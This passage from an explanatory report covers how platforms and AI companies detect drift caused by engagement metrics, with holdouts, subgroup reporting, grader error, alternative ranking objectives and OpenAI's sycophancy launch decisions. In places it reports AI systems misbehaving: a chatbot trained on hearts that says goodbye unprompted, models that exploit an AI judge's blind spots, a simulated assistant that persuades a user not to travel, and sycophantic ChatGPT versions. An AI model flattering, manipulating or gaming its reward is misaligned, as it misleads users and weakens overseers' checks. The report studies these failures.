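where n is the number of users in each group, p is the usual rate and d is the smallest change the team wants to detect. This gives about a four-in-five chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. Detecting a rise from 10.0% to 10.2% takes about 360,000 users per group, while a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,600. An effect ten times as large needs only a hundredth of the users, so a modest holdout could have caught the total increase in the example of thirty launches.

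Netflix's experiment ran for 60 days in early 2025 and included 8.56 million subscribers. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every update. Viewing time was 0.37% higher in the updated group. Aridor and colleagues also measured how concentrated the recommendations were by squaring each title's share of recommendations and adding up the results. The total would be 1 if every recommendation were for the same title. This measure fell by 5.7%, and the same measure for what people played fell by 1.2%. Recommendations moved from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones.

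None of the updates was designed to favour titles by popularity, so this shift was behavioural drift, though apparently harmless. All the researchers worked for Netflix, which has an interest in showing that its updates help people find things to watch, but it wouldn't have needed to measure concentration if it only wanted good news about engagement. The experiment can't show which update caused the shift, because the holdout group missed all of them together.

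#### How long to wait

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. The participants mostly agreed that short tests get the direction of an effect right. In a review of 200 Netflix experiments, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

The exceptions include changes to content quality, which matter most here. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking formula with fewer penalties for low-quality posts such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher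 than in the holdout group.

The measured size of an effect can also depend on how long a test runs. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes an experiment that ranked podcasts by how much long-term listening they were likely to produce. In the eighth week, people in the test group spent 1.7% more time on podcasts, but the effect had taken many weeks to build up, so early results could have severely understated it.

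The 95% figure is also about business decisions. Even if a two-week test predicted retention perfectly, it would not measure changes in charged posts unless someone counted them.

Long holdouts require engineers to maintain old versions, and some users miss out on improvements. They can also expose people to harm. For example, Meta says it exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure how well its enforcement works. A holdout from a safety measure should be small and have a fixed end date. According to *SQR* (2018), a paper on online experiments, most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything, so a team should write down the question it wants to answer before it starts.

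#### Contaminated holdouts

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of users with the ranked feed. It measured amplification, which is how much more likely people with the ranked feed were to see a given set of tweets. In Canada, ranking amplified tweets by Liberal politicians by 43% and those by Conservatives by 167%. In six of the seven countries studied, it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one.

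When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. The two measures can differ because a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach the same ten people on the chronological feed, and each reaches twenty on the ranked one. Each has 100% amplification. If both reach the same twenty people, the party's amplification is also 100%, but if their audiences are entirely different, the party reaches forty people and its amplification is 300%. A monitoring plan should therefore specify in advance whether amplification will be measured for individuals or for groups.

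The holdout was also contaminated in two ways. People with the chronological feed still saw posts that users of the ranked feed had shared, so ranking influenced both groups. Huszár and colleagues expect this made the differences between the groups look smaller than they were. The experiment also changed the system it was measuring, because Twitter had used those differences to improve its ranking.

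If a team freezes an old version of a recommender for comparison and never retrains it, that version gets worse at handling new content, which makes the current version look better than it is. If the team retrains it on everyone's data, the old version learns from people whose behaviour the new one has shaped. Training it only on data from the holdout group avoids this, but the group may be too small to train a good model. Sigerson and colleagues add that separating the data can make an experiment a poor guide to what happens after launch. A team with the resources could run both kinds of holdout and use the difference between them as a measure of how uncertain the result is.

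### Randomly ranked posts

Suppose charged posts have risen from 30% to 40% of the feed, and the team says this is because people want more of them. Clicks can't show whether the team is right, because people click on what the system shows them. If the platform fills 1% of the slots at random, the team can see how people react to posts the ranking did not choose for them.

If people click on randomly placed charged posts as often as they did last year, demand hasn't risen, and the change has come from the ranking. If they click more often, their tastes may have changed. A rise only among people on the current version suggests that the feed has changed its users, while a rise in the holdout group as well suggests an outside cause, such as an election. A rise in both groups could also mean that authors have learned to write more provocative posts, which would reach both groups.

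Random slots measure taste fairly cleanly, but they test only part of the system. If the platform fills them at random from the 1,700 or so candidates that an earlier step selected, it will miss any drift in that step.

### Users the average hides

Suppose a harmful pattern, such as scrolling past 3 a.m., affects 10% of users. An update doubles this to 20% among the most vulnerable 2% of users and has no effect on anyone else. The average rises from 10.0% to 10.2%, so by the rule above the team would need 360,000 users per group to detect the change. If it reported results for the vulnerable users separately, it would need only about 150 of them per group, or about 7,500 users per group overall.

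Average retention can also rise while a platform is losing its most loyal users. Suppose 100 casual users and 100 regular users join a platform every week. Each week, half of the casual users and 5% of the regulars leave, so the numbers settle at 200 casual users and 2,000 regulars. The platform then tries a version that cuts the weekly loss of casual users to 25% but raises the loss of regulars to 7%.

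| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users who leave in the first week | 100 | 50 |
| Regulars who leave in the first week | 100 | 140 |
| Total who leave in the first week | 200 | 190 |
| Users in the long run | 2,200 | about 1,830 |

The new version would look successful in a one-week test, although it would eventually shrink the platform by a sixth. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows mathematically how this can happen. Separate figures for the two groups would reveal the problem in the first week.

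Other research also suggests reporting heavy users separately. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found that recommendations in a simulated shop widened the range of purchases mainly for medium and heavy buyers, and hardly at all for light ones. For chat assistants, the kind of conversation may matter as much as the kind of user. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on hearts, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Emotional dependence also seems most likely in those conversations, so a company should report them separately.

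Short tests also include too many highly active users and miss people who don't visit during the test. A team should therefore report results for light users as well.

The team should define its groups before the test, using earlier behaviour, since an update could change who counts as a heavy user. It should also keep the list short, because testing twenty groups at the usual significance level would produce about one false alarm even if nothing had changed. Vulnerable users are harder to define, and inferring that someone has a gambling problem raises privacy concerns. A less intrusive approach is to use settings people have chosen themselves, such as a time limit or a block on gambling ads.

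### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can study a platform's recommender without internal access by creating accounts that follow a script. One account might watch every video about sadness to the end and skip everything else, while another, with the same stated age and country, watches every video for the same length of time. The difference between the two feeds shows how the system responds to an interest in sadness, and repeating the script every few months shows whether that response is changing. The second account is needed because the first account's feed could also show more sad videos if people were uploading more of them.

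Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* cites research in France from October 2025, which found that TikTok draws children and young people who show an interest in mental health into videos that romanticise self-harm and suicide. That would be serious however many users it affects, but the finding doesn't show whether the feed has become worse over time or whether an engagement metric is responsible.

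*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) explains that studies using automated accounts are often criticised because a feed largely reflects what its user has done. If the accounts don't behave like real people, the studies can't show that the algorithm amplifies anything for real people. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking volunteers to donate data from their own feeds, though volunteers may not be typical users.

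The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, which used volunteers' feeds, also measured how much the ranking amplified individual accounts. They counted how often each author appeared in the ranked feeds and subtracted how often they appeared in the chronological ones. Elon Musk, who owned the company, had the largest difference by a wide margin. The news site Platformer had reported that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which Musk denied. The audit is consistent with that report but can't confirm it, because an engagement-based ranking would also favour an author whose tweets get an unusual number of reactions.

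### Is the metric the cause?

A rise in charged posts in the autumn may have causes other than the metric, such as an election or an influx of new users with different tastes. Suppose existing users still see 30% charged posts, but new users, who see 50%, now make up a fifth of the audience. The average rises to 34% although no existing user's feed has changed. The earlier measurements can rule out some of these explanations, but only a direct test of the metric can rule out the rest.

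| Cause | Fixed test users and posts | Holdout group on the old version | Groups given more weight on the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| News or season | No change | Changes too | Same as other groups |
| New users | No change | Changes too | Same as other groups |
| An update unrelated to the metric | Change | No change | Same as other groups |
| The metric | Change | No change | Change more than other groups |

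To test a metric's effect directly, the team gives random groups of users versions of the system that differ only in the weight on that metric. If it suspects the comment weight, it could try weights of 10, 15 and 20. Suppose charged posts then make up 36%, 40% and 43% of the three groups' feeds. An election can't explain the difference, because all three groups lived through the same one. If the share were 40% in every group, the team would have to look for another cause.

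Han and colleagues ran the clearest published test of this kind for a chat assistant. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and gave each version to a random group of users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% | |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

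The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies, even though the user hadn't tried to leave. Nobody intended this, but messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, though their answers stayed about the same length.

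This is strong evidence that the metric changed the chatbot's behaviour, since the increase in "bye" follows the weight and has a plausible explanation. Its main weakness is that the researchers report only one model at each weight. Two models trained the same way can differ by chance, and repeating each training run a few times would show by how much.

A company can also test several changes to its ranking at once, giving each to a separate group of users so it can tell which one worked. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook document, describes a plan to test which of three changes would best reduce inflammatory content during a crisis. Two limited reshares, and the third removed the part of the formula that rewarded expected reshares further down the chain. Facebook planned to divide 3% of users in several high-risk countries among the three changes, keep 1% as a control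 group and run the test for a month.

#### When there is no weight to change

If a company uses a metric only to choose which versions to ship, as the Times reports happened with the ChatGPT version called HH, the metric has no weight in training for the team to vary. The team can instead check whether the changes that raised the metric most in past tests also tended to increase the behaviour it is worried about.

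This comparison can mislead, a problem Sigerson and colleagues describe for tests of short-term and long-term outcomes. Suppose people who comment a lot also see more charged posts. If one group in a test happens to contain a few more of these people, both comments and charged posts will be higher in that group, even if the new version did nothing. Across hundreds of tests, these chance differences would create a convincing link between the two.

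The solution is to split the users in each test randomly into two halves, then measure the effect on comments in one half and the effect on charged posts in the other. Chance variation in one half does not affect the other, so any remaining link is likely to be real. The method needs many past tests, all with records of charged posts.

### Where monitoring fails

#### Unreliable graders

Nobody can read millions of answers, so companies use language models to grade them. Even a fairly good grader can make a change look much smaller than it is. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are sycophantic, and the grader catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. The measured rate is then 13.5%. If sycophancy doubles to 10%, the measured rate rises only to 17%, an increase of about a quarter.

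People can grade a random sample of the same answers to find out how often the grader is wrong, and the team can then correct the figures. When the team updates the grader, it should also regrade the old answers, or it might mistake a change in the grader for a change in the chatbot.

It is risky to use the same model to train a chatbot and to monitor it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained on an AI judge's scores can inherit the judge's blind spots and learn to exploit them. The same judge would then give high scores to the behaviour its scores had encouraged.

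#### Behaviours nobody listed

Probably no one at Meta would have listed "says goodbye too often" as a risk. Han and colleagues examined the chatbot's answers by hand, but they say this method doesn't scale and covers too little to catch subtler changes.

A partial solution is to train a program to tell the old version's answers from the new version's. If it is right only half the time on answers that weren't in its training data, it has found no difference. If it is right 80% of the time, something has changed, and people can read the answers it labelled with the highest confidence to find out what. Such a program would probably have detected the goodbyes, but it would also detect harmless changes, such as a new bullet style, so someone still has to judge whether a difference matters.

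#### Monitors that become targets

Goodhart's law applies to monitoring too. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop discussed a team that finds users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will be active on day 7, but day-7 activity will no longer predict day-60 activity well. Similarly, a team that has to keep a satisfaction score above a minimum could learn to show the survey only after the most popular posts.

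Public reports have the same weakness. Facebook publishes a list of its most widely viewed posts, and the Integrity Institute argues that the company could easily clean up the top 20 while leaving problems further down. The institute suggests publishing a weekly random sample of 10,000 views of public posts instead. If one view in a thousand were of a harmful post, the sample would contain about ten harmful views, and Facebook could lower that number only by reducing harmful views across the platform. The sample still wouldn't show whether a few people were seeing most of the harmful posts.

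A company can keep some of the prompts and test users in its own tests secret from the teams that build the system, and replace part of the set regularly. Before it retires anything, it should run both the old and new sets on at least one version of the system, so that it can still compare results from year to year.

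## Can a different objective keep a system on course?

A team that finds a metric is making its system worse can lower the metric's weight, but it still has to rank by something. Platforms have mostly responded by adding other signals to engagement. The options differ in their drawbacks and in how much evidence supports them.

### Survey-trained ranking

A platform can ask "Was this post worth your time?" about a small random sample of the posts people see. Few people answer, so the platform trains a model to predict the missing answers, as YouTube does, and adds the prediction to the ranking formula with its own weight.

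In the earlier example, a comment weight of 15 put post B above post A by 0.49 to 0.25. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call A worth her time, and 30% for B. Adding this prediction to the score with a weight of 1 puts A ahead by 0.85 to 0.79. Any weight above 0.8 would put A first.

A small share of users produces most of the likes and comments, but a random survey can also reach people who rarely react. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. Models predict people's survey answers only weakly, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which means the model explains about 4% of the variation. A weak prediction can still improve a feed over thousands of posts, as long as its errors aren't biased towards one kind of post. Several platforms found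 that the same model worked better on some subjects than on others, so they might need extra surveys on the difficult ones.

The best public result comes from Facebook, which added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020. Views of misinformation fell by 12%. There is less evidence about retention. Cunningham and colleagues write in their abstract that survey signals can increase it, but they are more cautious in the body of the paper. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. That doesn't show that ranking by it would bring people back, and the researchers knew of no clear public evidence that it would.

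Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, most people choose four or five, so YouTube once offered mainly flattering options, up to "absolutely outstanding". A platform can also try different wordings until one supports a decision it has already made. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A question chosen that way is a poor guide to what users think, even if Facebook was right to demote the posts that scored badly.

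Even if people answered a well-worded question honestly, some problems would remain. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference still showed readers attacks on their opponents.

### Quality ratings and user controls

A quality rating scores a post regardless of who sees it. The score can come from paid raters, a model trained on their ratings, or a simple rule. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice.

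Many workshop participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tend to be of lower quality, so a platform that rewards quality usually loses some engagement at first. Participants generally believed that the platform gains retention later. The Facebook and YouTube experiments described earlier fit this belief, because demoting low-quality posts reduced activity in the first weeks but raised it in the long run. Most platforms demote such posts, but this is not evidence that doing so improves retention, because they also do it to satisfy advertisers and regulators.

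The 2020 election experiments offer some indirect evidence that quality ratings work. When researchers switched people to a chronological feed, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds included quality measures. However, Facebook's emergency measures around the election may explain part of the difference.

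User controls, such as "see less like this" or a button that blocks an account, leave the judgment to the user. Apart from the follow button, only a few percent of people use these controls on most platforms, but their choices can still help everyone else. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict which posts people would dislike, using signals such as clicks on the X in a post's corner. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised the "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

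Once controls affect other people's feeds, some users will abuse them, for instance by reporting their opponents' posts. Platforms have responded by capping the effect of these signals, and some have explored scoring how far to trust each user's reports.

### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. A simple version scores each post by the lower of its approval rates in two groups.

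| | Approval among Democrats | Approval among Republicans | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post C | 70% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Post D | 35% | 30% | 32.5% | 30% |

Ranking by the average puts C first, and ranking by bridging puts D first. Pleasing Democrats even more would not improve C's bridging score.

X uses a related method to select Community Notes, which are corrections and context that users write for other people's posts. In 2022 Twitter's researchers found that the notes this method favoured scored higher for helpfulness and for correcting false information. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that those that attracted a politically diverse audience were of much higher quality than those that attracted a uniform one.

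But agreement between two groups doesn't make a post true or fair. An insult aimed at a small minority that both groups dislike could get a high bridging score, while a report of a real injustice that only one group cares about would get a low one. The platform also has to choose which groups' agreement to measure.

#### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. Three of the algorithms came from a competition judged by academics. The researchers recruited Americans who used these platforms on a computer and had them install a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of the five algorithms, and ran the experiment from September 2024 to February 2025.

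- Two algorithms moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as, for example, compassionate or well reasoned. One of these also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- The "diverse approval" algorithm replaced posts on political or social issues with ones that a language model expected both the average Democrat and the average Republican to value.
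- The last added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

The first two columns of results are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the usual level.

| Algorithm | Affective polarisation | Quality of users' experiences | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
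| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

Together the five algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one averaged about 40 points on a hundred-point scale, and it narrowed by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues say this reverses about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation. The 1.5-point change isn't statistically significant at the usual level, but the result for the full index is.

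The team found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Because the experiment had ten main outcomes, one false positive would not be surprising. The result is more believable because *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* found a similar change of 2.1 points after ten days.

Diverse approval is the algorithm most like the bridging method in the table of posts C and D, and it did worst. It had no detectable effect on polarisation and cut time on X by about a sixth. But this was a weak test of bridging, because a language model guessed the approval and the team had not systematically checked its guesses against real people's views. The algorithm also replaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow with posts from a shared pool. The differences in polarisation between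 the five algorithms are small compared with their margins of error, so the study can't establish which works best.

The most useful finding for a platform may be that two of the algorithms clearly increased time on X. If X tunes its feed to maximise time, it had missed some changes that would have increased time and made the feed less hostile. The paper's headline figures for time are supposed to cover all five algorithms, but they match those for the two constructive-post algorithms alone, so the separate figures are safer to use. Users also reported worse experiences with the added news and with the posts that challenged stereotypes.

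Nearly half of the 17,095 people who installed the extension removed it within a week or didn't complete a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably didn't cause the result. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide launch to have a larger effect, because the extension didn't run on phones and because people would start writing more constructive posts. Facebook's experience with comments suggests that people would adapt, though some might learn only to sound constructive.

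### Long-term value and the surrogate index

A company can keep a commercial goal but measure success over a longer period, for example by whether people are still using the product after a year. De Pasquale and colleagues note that such outcomes are hard to optimise because data is sparse and feedback is delayed. A team that has to decide on a launch this month can't wait a year for the result.

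A surrogate index is a forecast of the long-term outcome that combines several early ones. The team uses the records of past users to learn how their first week was related to what they did a year later. Suppose it finds that

chance of still using the app after a year = 0.20 + 0.08 × days active in the first week − 0.05 × posts hidden

In a test, a new version raises the average number of active days from 4.0 to 4.2 and the number of hidden posts from 0.3 to 0.5. The index rises from 0.505 to 0.511, so the team expects the new version to keep an extra 0.6% of users.

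This works only if the new version affects retention entirely through the measures in the index. The relationship between those measures and retention in the old data must also be causal and must still hold under the new version.

Daily notifications could break these assumptions. If they raise the average from four active days to five, the index predicts that an extra 8% of users will stay. But past users active for five days probably liked the app more than those active for four, and a notification doesn't make anyone like it more. It may also annoy people, which the index doesn't measure. Retention could fall while the forecast rises, much as engagement at Facebook rose and then fell when the company sent more notifications.

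The team could add more early measures, such as whether people mute notifications, but only for harms it has thought of. Selecting launches by the index makes the problem worse, because some of the versions with the highest forecasts will raise the index without retaining more users. A long-running holdout group would show how often the forecasts are wrong.

Even a perfect forecast has the same faults as the metric it predicts. If the metric is retention, someone who keeps coming back because of a gambling habit counts as a success.

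### Penalising changes in preference

A recommender that plans far ahead can also gain by changing its users. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested in simulations discourages this by keeping users' preferences close to a baseline that the designer trusts. The researchers used two baselines: the user's preferences at the start, and the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. With equal weights, the recommender tries to maximise

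value to the user now + value to her as she was at the start + value to her as she would have become with random recommendations

Suppose a woman enjoys comedies at 0.6 and gambling clips at 0.1, and random recommendations would leave her tastes unchanged. After weeks of gambling clips, she would enjoy them at 0.9. A system that counts only her current enjoyment would gain by pushing them, since 0.9 is more than 0.6. With all three terms, a gambling clip scores 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 1.1, while a comedy scores 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6, or 1.8.

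In the simulations, the penalty raised the value of the recommendations, judged by users' initial preferences, from about zero to 6.21. Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but few companies would accept it willingly. A real company can't see its users' preferences and would have to train on a model that estimates them. When the researchers did this, engagement fell by 14%.

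This penalty doesn't stop a recommender from narrowing someone's tastes. If the system pushed comedies until the woman liked only comedies, at 0.9, a comedy would score 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6, or 2.1, which beats 1.8. She already liked comedies, so the formula barely penalises the change. Yet it would penalise a system that taught her to love opera, if she had disliked opera at first and would not have come to like it from random recommendations. The researchers accept that their approach will sometimes penalise harmless changes. They also designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from changing users, so their results don't show how much real recommenders would gain from the penalty.

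### Rewarding an assistant for what happens later

Chat assistants need a different kind of long-term objective, because training on users' approval of each answer can reward flattery. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. They intend it for personal advice and emotional support, and accept ordinary preference training for coding and summarising.

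They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the person from facing the truth, but training that scores one answer at a time never penalises it. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of reward that could:

1. The cheapest scores each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user consider another person's perspective. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes.
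2. A more expensive method trains a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. The assistant can then get a reward at each step instead of one at the end.
3. The most expensive compares whole conversations and favours those that left people with less regret or greater clarity. This requires asking people days or weeks later.

The second method is close to a surrogate index and can fail in the same way. The third uses real outcomes, but a user's regret after a month depends on much more than what a chatbot told her, and people who are doing badly may not answer the follow-up. An assistant trained to reduce regret could also learn to persuade people not to regret bad decisions, or to discourage them from taking any risk. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model that couldn't book a trip learned to persuade the user not to go.

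Social platforms' experience suggests that general well-being would be a very noisy reward. Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,400 people per group, by the earlier rule for test sizes. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works", and that reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers is possible but raising general well-being is quite difficult. An assistant might learn more from a specific outcome, such as whether a user had the difficult conversation with her boss that she had been planning.

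Anderson and colleagues argue for trying these rewards, but they didn't train a model, so their paper isn't evidence that the rewards work. They answer doubts about measurement by arguing that companies already optimise for approval and retention without checking how doing so affects people's lives in the long run.

### Gaming the new measure

When Facebook rewarded comments, authors learned to provoke them, and they would learn to raise any of these scores too, for example by ending a video with a request for five stars. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward nuance but dropped the nuance classifier because it mostly measured comment length. On a real platform, authors could have scored high on nuance by padding their comments.

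Using several measures helps, but only if a gain on one can't make up for a loss on another. Suppose a new version raises engagement by 5% and lowers survey ratings by 2%. If the company adds the two changes with equal weights, the version passes. If it requires that neither measure get worse, the version fails. Several measures can also leave out the same people. Engagement, viewer surveys and retention all leave out a person attacked in a post, unless she is one of its viewers.

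Another defence is to rotate the measures. A platform could train on "worth your time" answers for a year and judge the result by a question it had kept out of training, such as whether people want more posts like this one. If the first score rises and the second doesn't, the system has probably learned to raise one score without improving the feed. Because answers depend heavily on wording, the platform would have to ask the old and new questions together for a while to compare them. Little public evidence exists on how well rotation works.

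### Deciding what is good for users

A company that optimises for well-being has to decide what counts as well-being, and many people would not want a technology company to decide that for them. But ranking by engagement also requires value judgments. Facebook, for example, decided that a significant comment was worth thirty likes without giving users a say.

The objection is even stronger for well-being, because the company may override what a user asks for in the moment. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement briefly, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

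Defaults have a large effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on their posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. If users had to find a well-being mode in a menu, nearly all of them would therefore keep using a system optimized for the old objective.

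Companies could instead ask every user to choose between equally prominent options, and explain what each one optimises. One platform at the workshop increased use of its controls as much as tenfold with measures such as prompting people or making the controls easier to find. Companies would also have to keep offering the new mode even if it worked so well that people needed the product less.

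## Who can stop a change that the metrics favour?

A better objective doesn't help unless someone can and will reject a version that raises the company's main metric. The people who notice a problem often lack that power, and those who have it are often judged on the metric. At Facebook, the integrity team could propose weakening the reward for reshares, but Zuckerberg made the decision, and he would not accept a material loss of meaningful social interactions (MSI).

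OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it launched HH, a version of its GPT-4o update, against the advice of its Model Behavior team. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tried those on users. The Model Behavior team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, but it had no finished test for sycophancy to support its doubts, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

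People can make such a decision in good faith. Lambert (2025) estimates in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. Most of them looked good. Slightly odd models are common, and it can be hard to say what is odd about them. A manager who ships a bad version can point to the test results, but blocking a good one means giving up a measured gain because of a colleague's hunch.

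Lambert also says that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies aren't thinking about retention at all. This can be true even if, as the Times reported, return rates were an important measure at OpenAI, because the trainers can try to make a helpful model while the product managers choose the version that brings people back.

Return rates are also a risky target for the people making that choice. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely people may use it more. But a manager with a target for daily use could still meet it partly through the users who are doing worst.

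### What OpenAI promised

Before the April update, OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users. Tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress. In May 2025 OpenAI announced several changes:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems with hallucination (made-up facts), deception, reliability or personality could block it.
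- Testers' impressions or imperfect measurements could be enough to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the launch review, and hands-on testing would carry more weight.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The promise to let testers' impressions outweigh an A/B test matters most, because it covers what happened in April. But OpenAI didn't name the person who approves a model's behaviour, or say how serious testers' doubts must be or who can overrule them. OpenAI could keep the promise as written and still launch HH if the person responsible decided the doubts were too vague.

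### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, gives sycophancy scores from a fixed set of prompts, which fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal. If the same grader produced that score and these results, the results are a weaker check.

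OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added tests for emotional reliance in October 2025. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) then published 596 prompts that test whether OpenAI's models follow its written rules for their behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, at 89%, but it also graded the answers, so it may have favoured its own style. Guo and Wolfe don't say that a low score blocks a launch.

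The system cards for two later updates to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), have no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it internally. They do include long simulated conversations with users who try to draw out bad replies. The August 2026 card gives the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies:

| Version | Self-harm conversations | Emotional reliance conversations |
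|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% | 96.1% |

The drop in the self-harm score between June and August was statistically significant. OpenAI launched the August model anyway, saying it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the offline and online results differed. It had made the same promise when it launched GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

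As in April 2025, OpenAI had good results from real users and launched despite a warning from another test. But this time it had looked for harmful replies, which is a much better check than asking whether people liked the model. The check's value depends on how many conversations it covered, which OpenAI doesn't report. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves self-harm, and the share of those with a bad reply rises from 3% to 10%. In 100,000 random conversations per group, OpenAI would expect about three bad replies from the old model and ten from the new one, too small a difference to be statistically significant at the usual level.

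The choice of baseline also matters. The August model did worse than the June one on self-harm, but better than all the earlier versions in the table. The same model, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored 92.4% on the self-harm test in the May card and 81.6% in the August one. OpenAI warns that its graders and test data change, so outsiders can't track a model's behaviour from card to card unless OpenAI reruns the old versions, as it did here.

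These tests also have a narrow purpose. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental health measures only track whether the model violated policy. An answer that flatters the user can still comply with the policy.

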